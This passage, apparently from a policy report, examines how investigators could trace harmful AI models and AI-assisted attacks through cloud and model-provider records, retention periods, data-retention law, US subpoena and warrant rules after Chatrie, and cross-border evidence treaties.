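Suppose attackers are using 100 accounts. They stole 50, opened 40 under invented names and opened 10 under their own names. Identity checks then block 30 of the accounts with invented names. If the blocked attackers give up, 70 accounts remain, and 10 of them (14%) lead directly to the attacker, up from 10%. If they buy 30 stolen accounts instead, the share stays at 10%, and the number of accounts that lead to an innocent owner rises from 50 to 80.

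Banking, the usual model for these rules, offers limited guidance. Daniel told The Record that know-your-customer rules introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the financial industry billions, but that figure doesn't measure how many criminals the rules exposed. NSTAC points out that banks can see the content of the transactions they process, while infrastructure companies generally can't see what their customers are doing. A bank can therefore compare a customer's stated business with its payments, but a cloud company that has verified a biotech firm may have no way of knowing whether the firm is training a model of proteins or a model for writing malware.

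A verified identity therefore gives investigators a real person or organisation to question, but it doesn't prove who acted, as with Modal's customer in the Hugging Face case. Investigators also need evidence of who was using the account at the time, and the account holder's computer may be the best place to look. Finding the agent's session logs there would make the case against the account holder much stronger, while finding malware that steals passwords would mean the attacker may be someone else.

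## How long the records last

Cloud providers keep most detailed logs for one to three months unless the customer arranges to keep them longer. They tend to keep customers' names and bills for years. Investigators who start after the logs are deleted may therefore learn who a provider's customers were but not what they did.

### Audit, network and storage logs

The three largest cloud companies all keep a basic audit log by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a log of the past 90 days of management events, such as the creation of a virtual machine, which customers can view and nobody can alter. Azure's equivalent also lasts 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, and is the only place where Azure stores the name of whoever created a resource. A rented machine may therefore still be running after the record of who set it up has expired.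 Google Cloud keeps its records of administrative changes and logins for 400 days, and customers can't shorten that period.

Network and storage logs at AWS and Google usually exist only if the customer turned them on. Azure's network security group logs are also off by default, according to Tenable's security checklist *7.5 Ensure that Network Security Group Flow Log retention period*, which recommends keeping them for more than 90 days.

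| Record | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to resources | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days |
| Network traffic | Off; customer chooses the period | Off; customer chooses the period | Off; 30 days once on |
| Reading of stored files | Off; customer chooses the period | Off; customer chooses the period | Off for most services; 30 days once on |

CloudWatch, AWS's log storage service, keeps logs indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, according to Cloudaware, which sells cloud-management software. A customer who turns on network logging at AWS and forgets about it may therefore end up with years of records.

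Logs can be lost early if the customer closes the account. AWS lets customers reopen a closed account for 90 days. After that, it typically deletes the account's log stores and storage buckets permanently, so a customer who had arranged to keep logs there for ten years could lose them about three months after closing the account. Logs in a separate account that stays open should survive. This helps a company investigating its own leak, but not someone investigating a model maker who wanted the logs deleted.

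These periods cover the copies customers can see. The companies may keep internal copies longer, but they don't publish a schedule for them.

### Prompts and replies

Model providers delete most content after about a month, and the exceptions determine which attacks remain traceable. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a limit of 30 days for ordinary API requests, but if an automated classifier flags a request as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. An attack that the classifier misses would therefore normally leave no evidence after a month. Once the text of a flagged request is deleted, investigators could still tell from the score that an account had sent something suspicious, but not what it was.

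Google keeps records from the Gemini API, its service for developers, for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its business cloud platform, the period depends on the model and the contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For most of its own models on that platform, Google logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google logs everything sent to certain powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

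| Service | Prompts and replies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Fine-tuning jobs and files stay until the customer deletes them; zero retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; zero retention by agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, version 5 onwards | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation; temporary zero retention for some Fable customers |
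| Gemini API | 55 days | None stated for particular customers |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, designated Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for some approved projects |

Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the 30-day retention period for Fable and Mythos as a minimum. In practice it is close to a maximum, because the data is then deleted automatically unless there is an investigation or a legal duty to keep it.

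A provider may keep some data even under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the contract says. It can also move a customer to an arrangement in which it stores encrypted prompts that its staff can't read unless the law requires it.

Some business records last much longer than prompts. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations audit their own use of Claude, and its activity feed is kept for six years. The API also provides transcripts of sessions on users' machines, in apps such as Claude Code, which are kept for six years by default. An employer investigating an employee's misuse might therefore have a full transcript long after the ordinary request log has been deleted.

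### What the law requires

Retention laws include identity rules, which require providers to keep the customer's name, address and payment details, and usage rules, which require them to keep logs of what happened on their systems. Without usage logs, investigators can't tie a name to a particular training job. If they have only the logs, they may trace the activity no further than an account with invented details.

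| Rule | Identity records | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 US proposal, not in force | 2 years after the account was closed or last used | None, apart from login addresses and times |
| India's CERT-In directions, 2022 | 5 years after the customer leaves | 180 days |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, 2017 | Real names for some services, with no period given | At least 6 months |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 7 years, for very large customers | Login addresses and times only |
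| EU AI Act | None for cloud customers | At least 6 months, for high-risk AI systems |

Directions from India's national cybersecurity agency come closest to covering both. Cloud companies and virtual server hosts must record each customer's validated name, contact details, reason for renting, rental dates and assigned IP addresses. The dates and addresses are particularly useful to investigators because they can connect a named customer to traffic in someone else's logs. The 180-day rule applies to service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies. A hobbyist who rents a server has no such duty, and the directions don't require the host to record what happens inside the hobbyist's machine.

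China's law requires network operators to keep "relevant" network logs for at least six months but doesn't specify which logs are relevant to a training job. An operator could comply by recording logins and security events and still have no record of a customer saving a model file.

SB 1047 would have applied to operators of large computing clusters only when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A two-hour fine-tune on eight processors would have been far below that threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

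The EU AI Act's log-keeping duties apply to finished systems in use. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs could show how a hiring system rejected someone, but not who trained the underlying model. The Act places no general duty on cloud companies to log their customers' training jobs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

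### A search that begins in month 16

Consider a model that someone trains on rented processors in month 0. The maker closes the account in month 1 and posts the model in month 4. It causes serious harm in month 14, and in month 16 investigators start asking where it came from. They need records that are about 487 days old:

16 × 30.4 ≈ 487 days

The table shows how long records of the training job would last under each policy or rule, assuming that it applied to the provider.

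| Policy or rule | Record | Last available | Use in month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud network log, if on | Transfer of the finished model | Month 1 | None |
| AWS and Azure audit logs | Who created the machines | Month 3 | None |
| AWS customer's own longer logs | Whatever the customer recorded | About month 4 | None |
| India and China, usage logs | System or network activity | About month 6 | None |
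| Google Cloud audit log | Who created the machines | Month 13 | None |
| 2024 US proposal | Name, payment details and logins | Month 25 | A list of verified foreign customers |
| India, identity records | Name, dates of hire and IP addresses | Month 61 | Customers who were renting in month 0 |
| SB 1047 | Identity and logins | Month 84 | Only customers with enormous training runs |

Even Google's 400-day log would have expired about four weeks before the harm happened. By month 16, only records kept under the identity rules would have survived. Under the US proposal, the provider could hand over thousands of correct names with no way to choose among them. Login times would rule out customers who weren't active that month, but most paying customers probably were.

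Old invoices might help a little more, because tax and accounting laws commonly require companies to keep them for several years. Investigators could still use them to rule out customers who rented too little computing power, but many others would remain.

More records would remain if somebody recognised the model as dangerous when it first appeared in month 4. The Indian and Chinese logs would have about two months left and Google's audit log about nine. AWS would be about to delete the contents of the closed account, so a delay of a week or two could mean losing any saved checkpoint.

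Prompts from the harmful incident itself disappear even faster. If the attacker used a hosted model in month 14, an ordinary 30-day log would be gone by month 15. Google's 55-day retention period would end just before the search began. The EU's six-month rule would preserve the logs until month 20, but only if the attacker used a high-risk system whose operator obeyed the law.

### How quickly people discover intrusions

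For attacks, the delay is often much shorter than 16 months. Google's Mandiant put the median time between intrusion and discovery at 11 days for the cases it investigated in 2024. IBM's 2025 survey found that identifying and containing a data breach took 241 days on average. Cloudaware puts the average time to detect one at 210 days but doesn't date the figure.

These figures measure different things. IBM's includes the time it takes to contain the breach, and the companies studied different sets of victims. Averages also give much more weight to the few intrusions that go unnoticed for years. If victims discover nine intrusions after 10 days each and a tenth after two years, the median is 10 days, but the average is:

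(9 × 10 + 730) ÷ 10 = 82 days

If request logs are kept for 30 days and an attack is discovered on day 11, investigators have 19 days to work out which model provider to ask before the earliest prompts are deleted. That seems feasible for many attacks, but not for slow ones. The SolarWinds hackers, who later reached several US government agencies, first entered the software company's network in September 2019. The public learned of the campaign in December 2020, and that 15-month gap is longer than any default retention period in the cloud table.

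Malware can go undiscovered even longer. SentinelLABS found MalTerminal in 2025, but it dated from 2023 or earlier. Comparable statistics for harmful models don't seem to exist, so it is unclear whether 14 months between training and harm is typical. Long delays are at least plausible, because a model file can circulate for as long as people want to use it.

### The case against keeping more

A company that stores prompts for longer puts more data at risk in a single break-in. If traffic is steady, extending retention from 30 days to the 487 needed in the example would expose about 16 times as much. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret keys an attacker could have used.

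Business customers raise this objection most forcefully. Many had confidential material they couldn't leave with an outside company, even for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers whose rules restrict who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Some would also have had to update contracts and tell all their own customers that another company was storing data. Axios reported that Anthropic had predicted its retention rule would be unpopular and bring "real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors didn't do the same.

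Anthropic had a serious reason for wanting the data. Attackers had been using credentials stolen from business customers, and this misuse is hard to spot without comparing activity over time. Letting customers hold the data themselves, with automated systems sending them any alerts, may reduce the risk of one huge theft from Anthropic. But customers then pay for the storage, and an investigator has to approach each one separately.

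Storage itself need not be very expensive for a large model provider. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, produces 4 terabytes of text:

4 × 487 ≈ 1,950 terabytes over 16 months

At a typical cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, that comes to about $39,000 a month. Backups, searches and the staff to control access would add to the cost, and a small hosting company recording all its network traffic could find the burden much heavier. For the largest providers, privacy is a stronger objection than cost.

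Longer retention may also discourage lawful activity. A journalist might avoid renting a server to analyse leaked documents if the host had to keep a record of the rental for five years. After India issued its directions, several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their servers from the country. VPNs hide users' IP addresses from the sites they visit, so these companies had a commercial interest in refusing to keep records. Their departure also left Indian investigators with fewer companies from which they could easily demand records.

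European law makes a blanket rule for keeping logs particularly difficult. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The chance that some customer's model will one day cause harm is a weak reason to keep everybody's logs, so a government would probably have to create a specific legal duty to keep them.

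Such a duty would then be subject to review by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down an EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) applied similar reasoning to national laws. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law with retention periods of only four and ten weeks, so a short period doesn't by itself make general retention lawful.

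Most of these rulings concern communications companies, but in its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court found that the GDPR also prevents countries from requiring hosting companies to keep personal data on all their users indiscriminately. The same reasoning may well apply to cloud companies that host customers' software.

The court allows some exceptions. Governments may order general retention of communications data for a limited time when they face a genuine and serious threat to national security. They may also require companies to keep basic identity data to fight crime and, under stricter conditions, the IP addresses people connected from. In a 2024 ruling on online copyright infringement, the court accepted general retention of IP addresses for ordinary crimes too, if companies store them separately from other data that could reveal someone's private life.

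These exceptions favour the records that intrude least on privacy, which are also the least useful for connecting a person to a training job. An EU rule modelled on India's identity requirements might survive a legal challenge, but one requiring two years of detailed usage logs for every customer probably wouldn't.

EU governments still want a replacement for the directive struck down in 2014. An expert group convened by the Commission recommended common retention rules in 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission published a roadmap that included an assessment of possible new legislation. Germany's governing parties agreed the same year on a narrower measure requiring internet providers to store IP addresses for three months. That could help investigators identify whoever uploaded a model if they began soon after the upload, but it would not help in the 16-month example.

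### Large jobs, summaries and quick freezes

Cloud providers could limit the intrusion by keeping detailed logs for longer only for very large jobs. This would affect few customers, and most would be companies, whose business records get less protection under EU data law than an individual's. The cost would also be small compared with the price of the job. The logs would help investigators trace a frontier model trained in secret, but not a small harmful fine-tune.

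A short summary of every job would cover small jobs as well. The provider could record the account, the start and end times, the number and type of processors, and the amount of data that left the machine each day. At 500 bytes per job, a provider with a million jobs a day would need:

500 × 1,000,000 × 730 = 365 gigabytes for two years

These records would fit on a laptop. In month 16, investigators could use them to list the accounts that had run a job of the right size and made a transfer as large as the model. If the provider also kept hashes of large model files, investigators might find an exact match, though a maker can change a file so that its hash no longer matches. The provider could still delete its detailed logs after a month or two.

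Summaries can reveal private information too. A competitor who saw that a small company rented 500 processors every night might infer that it was preparing a new product. But a thief would learn far less from two years of summaries than from two years of prompts, and summaries seem the best compromise for tracing a model. They would be much less useful for tracing an attack made through a hosted model, because the text of the requests is often the best evidence of such an attack.

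For attacks, a quick freeze may work better. The provider keeps its normal short retention period but stops deleting records for particular accounts when investigators ask. The Court of Justice accepts this for serious crime, under conditions. A freeze 11 days after an intrusion would preserve most of a 30-day log. India's directions could speed this up, because they require organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them.

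A freeze can't restore records that are already gone. In month 14 of the example, it would save only names and perhaps some invoices. Investigators also have to know which company to ask. If they don't, they may be tempted to ask every provider to freeze everything.

A freeze that broad has much the same effect as general retention. OpenAI normally removes deleted business chats and old API content within 30 days unless it has a legal duty to keep them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a US judge ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case, and OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data lasted until September. A freeze limited to a few accounts would avoid most of that intrusion, but investigators can request one only after the victim's logs, a leaked API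 key or some other clue points to those accounts.

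## How investigators can lawfully obtain the records

In the United States, the main law on government access to cloud records is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It requires investigators to show more to get more private records. They can get a customer's name with a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, but they generally need a search warrant to read the customer's files. Congress wrote the Act when businesses sent data to outside firms for processing, so it fits rented AI processors fairly well, though it fits conversations with an AI model less well.

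### What the Act covers

The U.S. Code defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. A company that rents processors to anyone with a payment card fits this definition. A university that reserves its cluster for its own staff doesn't, nor does an AI company that tests models on its own machines, because neither is serving the public. The Act protects customers, so investigators can demand a company's records of its own activities with an ordinary subpoena, as Alabama did with OpenAI.

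For companies that serve the public, the Act separates the contents of communications from other records about a customer. Bills, scheduler records and telemetry are records about the customer, since the provider creates them and they don't reproduce anything the customer wrote or stored.

Weights are more like contents. The law treats almost any transfer of data as an electronic communication, so weights that a customer uploads should qualify. The Act also covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which fits the output of a training job well. It fits less well if the rented machine downloaded the parent model and the training data from public sites, because then the customer sent little except commands. A hash is even harder to classify, because it looks like a technical record but a match reveals exactly which file the customer had.

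It is unclear how the Act applies to prompts, for two reasons. First, its rules for contents held by a computing service apply only if the provider isn't authorised to read them to provide services other than storage or processing. A model provider whose terms let it train new models on customers' prompts might fall outside those rules. Second, the Act lets the recipient of a communication consent to its disclosure. A model provider could arguably hand over a prompt without a warrant if it counts as the recipient, but not if it is only processing text for the customer. Given this uncertainty, investigators would be wise to get a warrant.

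### The legal demands in order

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out most of the demands in the table. The emergency request, listed last, comes from a neighbouring section.

| Demand | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No one outside the agency | Nothing | No data yet, but the provider must keep what it has |
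| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, session times, IP addresses and payment details |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal case | Audit logs, bills, scheduler records and telemetry |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Stored files, weights and prompts |
| Emergency request | The provider | Danger of death or serious injury | Whatever the provider agrees to disclose |

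Investigators can send a preservation request as soon as they know which company to ask. The request lasts 90 days, and they can extend it for another 90. The provider only has to keep records it already has, so a request can't make it start a log that the customer never switched on.

The list of records that investigators can subpoena includes "any temporarily assigned network address", so they can take an IP address from a victim's log and ask the hosting company which customer had it at the time. The list also includes card and bank account numbers. It doesn't include how many processors the customer rented or how much data left the machine, so prosecutors would probably need a court order for those. They might argue that a subpoena covers the type of processor, as one of the "types of service utilized".

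If the server was rented through resellers, investigators have to subpoena each one in turn. If there are three resellers and each takes two weeks to answer, that adds six weeks.

To get a court order, investigators must offer "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation". This is a lower standard than probable cause. Evidence that someone uploaded the harmful model from a rented machine's IP address should be enough to get the machine's billing and activity records. The provider can ask the judge to narrow or cancel an order that covers an unusually large number of records or would be too burdensome.

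An order also requires a crime to investigate, which can be a problem when the harm comes from a model and not an attack. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as one of several laws that federal prosecutors can use against computer crime. The Act plainly covers break-ins, but publishing a model with its safety training removed is not in itself a break-in, so investigators would have to connect the model to some other offence. If a criminal used the model to write ransomware, the model's origin may be relevant to that case. The connection would be weaker if thousands of people had downloaded the model and nothing suggested that its maker knew the criminal.

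To issue a warrant, a judge must find a fair probability that the account contains evidence of a crime. The Act's text still allows investigators to get some contents with a subpoena or court order, if they notify the customer. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large providers now generally insist on one for contents of any kind. Investigators don't need to know which data centre holds the files, because a federal court with jurisdiction over the offence can issue the warrant.

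Investigators don't have to tell a customer when they obtain records, or when they obtain contents with a warrant. But the provider may tell the customer unless a court forbids it. A suspect who learns of the investigation could wipe a home computer or close accounts elsewhere, so investigators often ask for a secrecy order at the same time.

### What a provider can volunteer

A provider generally can't skip these steps by voluntarily giving the police its records. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* bars a company serving the public from knowingly giving a customer's records to a "governmental entity" unless an exception applies.

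The exceptions in the U.S. Code include the customer's consent and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. Consent could be very useful when someone has hijacked an account, because the real account holder will often want to help. The property exception could cover a customer who attacked the provider's own systems. It is harder to apply to a customer who paid for processors, trained a model on them and used it to harm someone else.

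The emergency exception lets a provider release both records and contents when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Disclosure can then take hours instead of weeks. An AI agent shutting down a hospital's equipment would probably qualify, but a leaked model file usually wouldn't. The provider can refuse. The U.S. Code requires reports to Congress on the number of accounts involved in emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, including a summary of cases the department closed without bringing charges.

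The ban on volunteering records covers only disclosures to American authorities. The Act defines "governmental entity" as federal, state and local bodies, and lets providers give non-content records to anyone else. An American cloud company can therefore tell another company or the French police who rented a server, unless its contracts or other privacy laws prevent it, but it can't simply tell the FBI. The Act restricts disclosing the contents of communications to anyone, including private companies and foreign police.

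### What private victims can get

A company whose systems were attacked can sue the unknown attacker as "John Doe" and ask the court for early discovery. In federal court, the two sides normally have to confer before either can demand evidence, which is impossible when the defendant is unknown. A judge can waive this rule for good cause. The company usually has to show that its claim is plausible, that it has tried to identify the defendant by other means, and that the records it wants are likely to reveal who the defendant is.

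If the judge agrees, the victim can subpoena the hosting company for the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses. The victim can't get the customer's files or prompts this way, because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. Once the victim has a name, it can demand the files from the defendant, although a guilty defendant may have deleted them by then. Judges often give the customer a few weeks to object before the hosting company answers, so getting a name will probably take one or two months.

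Copyright owners have a faster option under section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which lets them ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering a service provider to identify an alleged infringer. The owner doesn't have to file a lawsuit or persuade a judge, but must supply a copy of its takedown notice and swear that it will use the name only to protect its copyright.

This subpoena works best against a site that stores the file. Appeals courts have refused to apply it to internet providers that merely carry traffic. In 2011 a federal court in California also rejected a subpoena because the disputed material had already been removed when the owner sent its notice. A company whose weights have leaked should send its notice while the file is still online.

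It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, and no US appeals court appears to have decided the question. American copyright law protects original works by human authors. A developer could argue that the weights reflect its creative choices, because people choose the model's design, training data and settings, and that copyright already covers computer programs. But an automated process sets the individual numbers, and no person selects them for what they express.

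If the thief also published the developer's source code or documentation, the developer could base its copyright claim on those, which copyright can protect more clearly than the model file. The developer could also sue for theft of trade secrets, but it would then need early discovery to identify the thief. Victims of a deepfake model have a weaker copyright claim. They may own the rights to selfies used in training, but they would have to argue that the model file itself infringes those rights.

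### Chatrie and the third-party doctrine

Complying with the Stored Communications Act isn't always enough, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution separately forbids unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court long held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) traces the doctrine to rulings on bank records in 1976 and dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Investigators can get subscriber records without a warrant mainly because of this doctrine.

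In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court limited the doctrine. Investigators had used an order under the Act to get 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. The Court held that obtaining such records was a search and generally required a warrant.

The police in *Carpenter* already had a suspect, but the police in *Chatrie* had only a place and a time. According to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, and the police used a geofence warrant to ask Google which phones had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google first provided data on 19 users without naming them. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google provided those users' movements over a longer period. The police then chose three users for Google to identify, including Okello Chatrie.

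On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled by six votes to three that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours and Google held the data. The majority compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. It sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to a lower court, the Fourth Circuit. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and several law professors have since urged that court to find the warrant too broad.

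WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) stresses that the ruling applied "notwithstanding the third-party doctrine". The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information. But the holding concerns phone location, and the Court did not overrule the decisions on bank records and dialled numbers. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and complained that the majority had drawn no clear line.

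For cloud customers, the majority's reasoning gives the strongest protection to stored weights and training scripts, which resemble the documents it mentioned. A bill for renting eight processors is much closer to a bank record. Telemetry falls in between because it can be very detailed, but it tracks a machine rather than a person, and customers don't use it to record private thoughts.

Prompts probably deserve the same protection as documents, since people tell AI models about their health, work and relationships. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that prompts are not materially different from search queries. Colorado's highest court has held that Google searches are private, but Pennsylvania's has held that they are not.

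### Asking for every account that ran a similar job

If investigators can't connect a harmful model to a particular customer, they might ask a large compute provider to list every account that ran a job of a certain size between, say, 3 March and 22 April. As in *Chatrie*, they would start with an event and look for a suspect, and nearly everyone on the list would be innocent.

The closest comparison may be a tower dump, a list of every phone that connected to a mobile tower during a certain period. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) describes a ruling of 5 August 2026 in which Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, held that no warrant can authorise one. Investigators had limited their second set of applications to six locations, 10 to 30 minutes at each, and phones that had connected to at least two of the towers. Reeves still rejected them, because the phone companies would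 have to search everybody's records to find those phones. He also required probable cause for each phone in the results.

Some other courts have been more permissive. The Eighth Circuit upheld tower dump warrants in 2021, and a federal court in Michigan found no reasonable expectation of privacy in five hours of tower dump data. A federal court in Nevada took a view closer to Reeves's, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Appellate Court Sets Constitutional Limits on Tower Dump Warrants*. The Mississippi ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Yona reports for FindLaw that the government filed a notice of appeal on 3 September.

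The outcome for a list of computing jobs may depend on whether obtaining it counts as a search. The government could argue that these are ordinary business records that don't reveal where people sleep, worship or see a doctor. Taking part in modern life also rarely requires the use of eight data-centre processors. If a court agreed, the Mississippi ruling wouldn't apply, and investigators could use a court order under the Act. They would still have to persuade a judge that thousands of innocent customers' records were relevant, and the provider could object to the volume.

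That argument seems likely to succeed for a list based only on bills and scheduler records. It would be much weaker if investigators asked the provider to search every customer's stored files for similar weights. Searching thousands of people's private documents without a reason to suspect any of them closely resembles the general warrants the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent.

A search for one file's hash is harder to judge. The provider would check every customer's records but report only the accounts that had held that exact file. By Reeves's reasoning, this narrow result wouldn't excuse the broad search. Another judge might allow the search, since it would reveal nothing about the other customers except that they didn't have the file.

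Even with a lawfully obtained list, investigators would need more evidence before they could open anyone's files. In the earlier example of 5,000 matching jobs, a job flagged by one test had a 1.8% chance of being the right one, compared with 62% for a job flagged by two independent tests. The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause, but 1.8% is hardly a "fair probability", while 62% could well be enough. Investigators should therefore look for a second, independent match before asking to read anyone's files.

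Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence in *Chatrie* suggests a safer way to demand records. She objected that the warrant let the police choose which users to examine further without returning to a judge. The police first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. For computing jobs, a judge could fix the size, dates and matching criteria in advance, and the provider could replace customers' names with numbers. Investigators would then have to justify to the judge why they needed each name.

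Under the good-faith exception, courts generally admit evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a judge's warrant, even if a court later finds the warrant invalid. The UNC School of Government expects this exception to defeat Chatrie's own challenge. The exception becomes harder to rely on once courts have clearly rejected the method police used.

### Records in other countries

American investigators can often get data from an American provider even if it is stored abroad. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to produce data they control wherever it is located, so investigators can use a US warrant to obtain a customer's model weights from an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt.

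The provider can ask a court to cancel a demand for contents if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with the United States. It normally has 14 days to do so. The judge weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence and the penalties the provider might face abroad. The UK and Australia have agreements in force, but the EU does not appear to have one, so a provider worried about EU privacy law would have to rely on more general legal principles.

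These agreements also let each country's investigators send certain orders directly to the other's providers. British police investigating a serious crime can ask an American company for prompts without going through the US Justice Department, as long as they aren't targeting an American or someone in the United States.

Without an agreement, investigators usually need mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. Officials in both countries have to review the request, and a court in the receiving country may have to approve it. The European Commission has put the average time for this process at about ten months. Some requests fail. China, for example, forbids organisations to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement without official permission.

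The EU's e-Evidence Regulation provides a much faster route. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in participating EU countries have been able to send orders directly to a provider's representative in another member state. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

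A prosecutor can order the disclosure of subscriber data for any crime. Orders for contents and most traffic data require a judge. For these orders, the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although some computer crimes qualify automatically.

The regulation covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU, but it may not cover every AI service, because it applies to data processing only where storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud storage account qualifies, but a company that rents out processors by the hour or answers prompts might argue that its service does not. An American provider can give European police subscriber records, but the Stored Communications Act may prevent it from handing over contents. The regulation lets a provider raise such a conflict, which a court then has to resolve.

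The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information. If the provider didn't answer, its government would have 45 days to serve the provider with an order, and the provider would then have 20 days to produce the information. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and only Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2023.

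The UN cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, could have a wider reach because Russia and China took part. It provides for round-the-clock contact points and for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue critics abroad, since each country decides what counts as a serious crime.

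### The harmful-model case, step by step

Suppose criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, and the FBI finds evidence that they wrote it with an AI model posted anonymously on an American sharing site. Messages on a seized phone suggest that the model's maker was helping them, which lets investigators connect the model to a crime. The times in the table are based on the assumption that providers take two weeks to answer a subpoena, three to comply with a court order and four to comply with a warrant, and that each order or warrant takes a week to prepare. Real times vary a lot.

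| Step | Begins | Result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request to the sharing site | Day 1 | The site freezes its records that day |
| Subpoena to the sharing site | Day 2 | Day 16: the uploader's email and IP addresses |
| Preservation request and subpoena to the compute provider that owns the IP address | Day 16 | Day 30: the customer's name, card and login addresses |
| Court order to the compute provider | Day 30 | Day 58: bills, audit logs and telemetry |
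| Warrant to the compute provider | Day 58 | Day 93: stored weights and training scripts |
| Mutual legal assistance request about a foreign login address | Day 30 | About day 334: the internet customer's name |

Investigators could have a name in a month, but it might be false. While they waited for the job records, they could subpoena the bank that issued the card and the company that provided the email address. By day 58 they could compare the job's size and timing with the published model's size and upload time. If a machine sent out a file of the right size minutes before the upload, they would have a good case for a warrant.

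The compute provider's first 90-day freeze would last until day 106, which leaves less than two weeks after the warrant results are due. Investigators should renew it early, but even the extension would end on day 196, more than four months before the foreign internet company's answer would arrive. If that answer revealed a second account at the same compute provider, that account's logs might be gone, because nobody would have known to freeze them.

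The foreign step is also the one investigators can most easily start too late. Under the Budapest Convention, the FBI could use a round-the-clock contact point to ask the other country to preserve the login record for at least 60 days. Once the formal request arrived, the country would have to keep the record until it decided on the request. Preservation works only if the internet company still has the record on day 30. Police in that country could also open their own case and demand the name under local law, which might take days or weeks instead of ten months.

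The timetable depends on the uploader's IP address leading to a compute provider. If it leads to a proxy service with no useful records, investigators have no account to name in a subpoena. They could then ask likely providers for records of every job of the right size, but each provider might challenge the demand, and many of the logs would be deleted before a six-month dispute ended. Investigators should therefore first ask those providers to preserve the relevant records. The Act doesn't require a judge's approval for a preservation request, although one covering thousands of unnamed customers would probably end up in court too.

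## What subpoenas and warrants to hosting and AI companies have achieved

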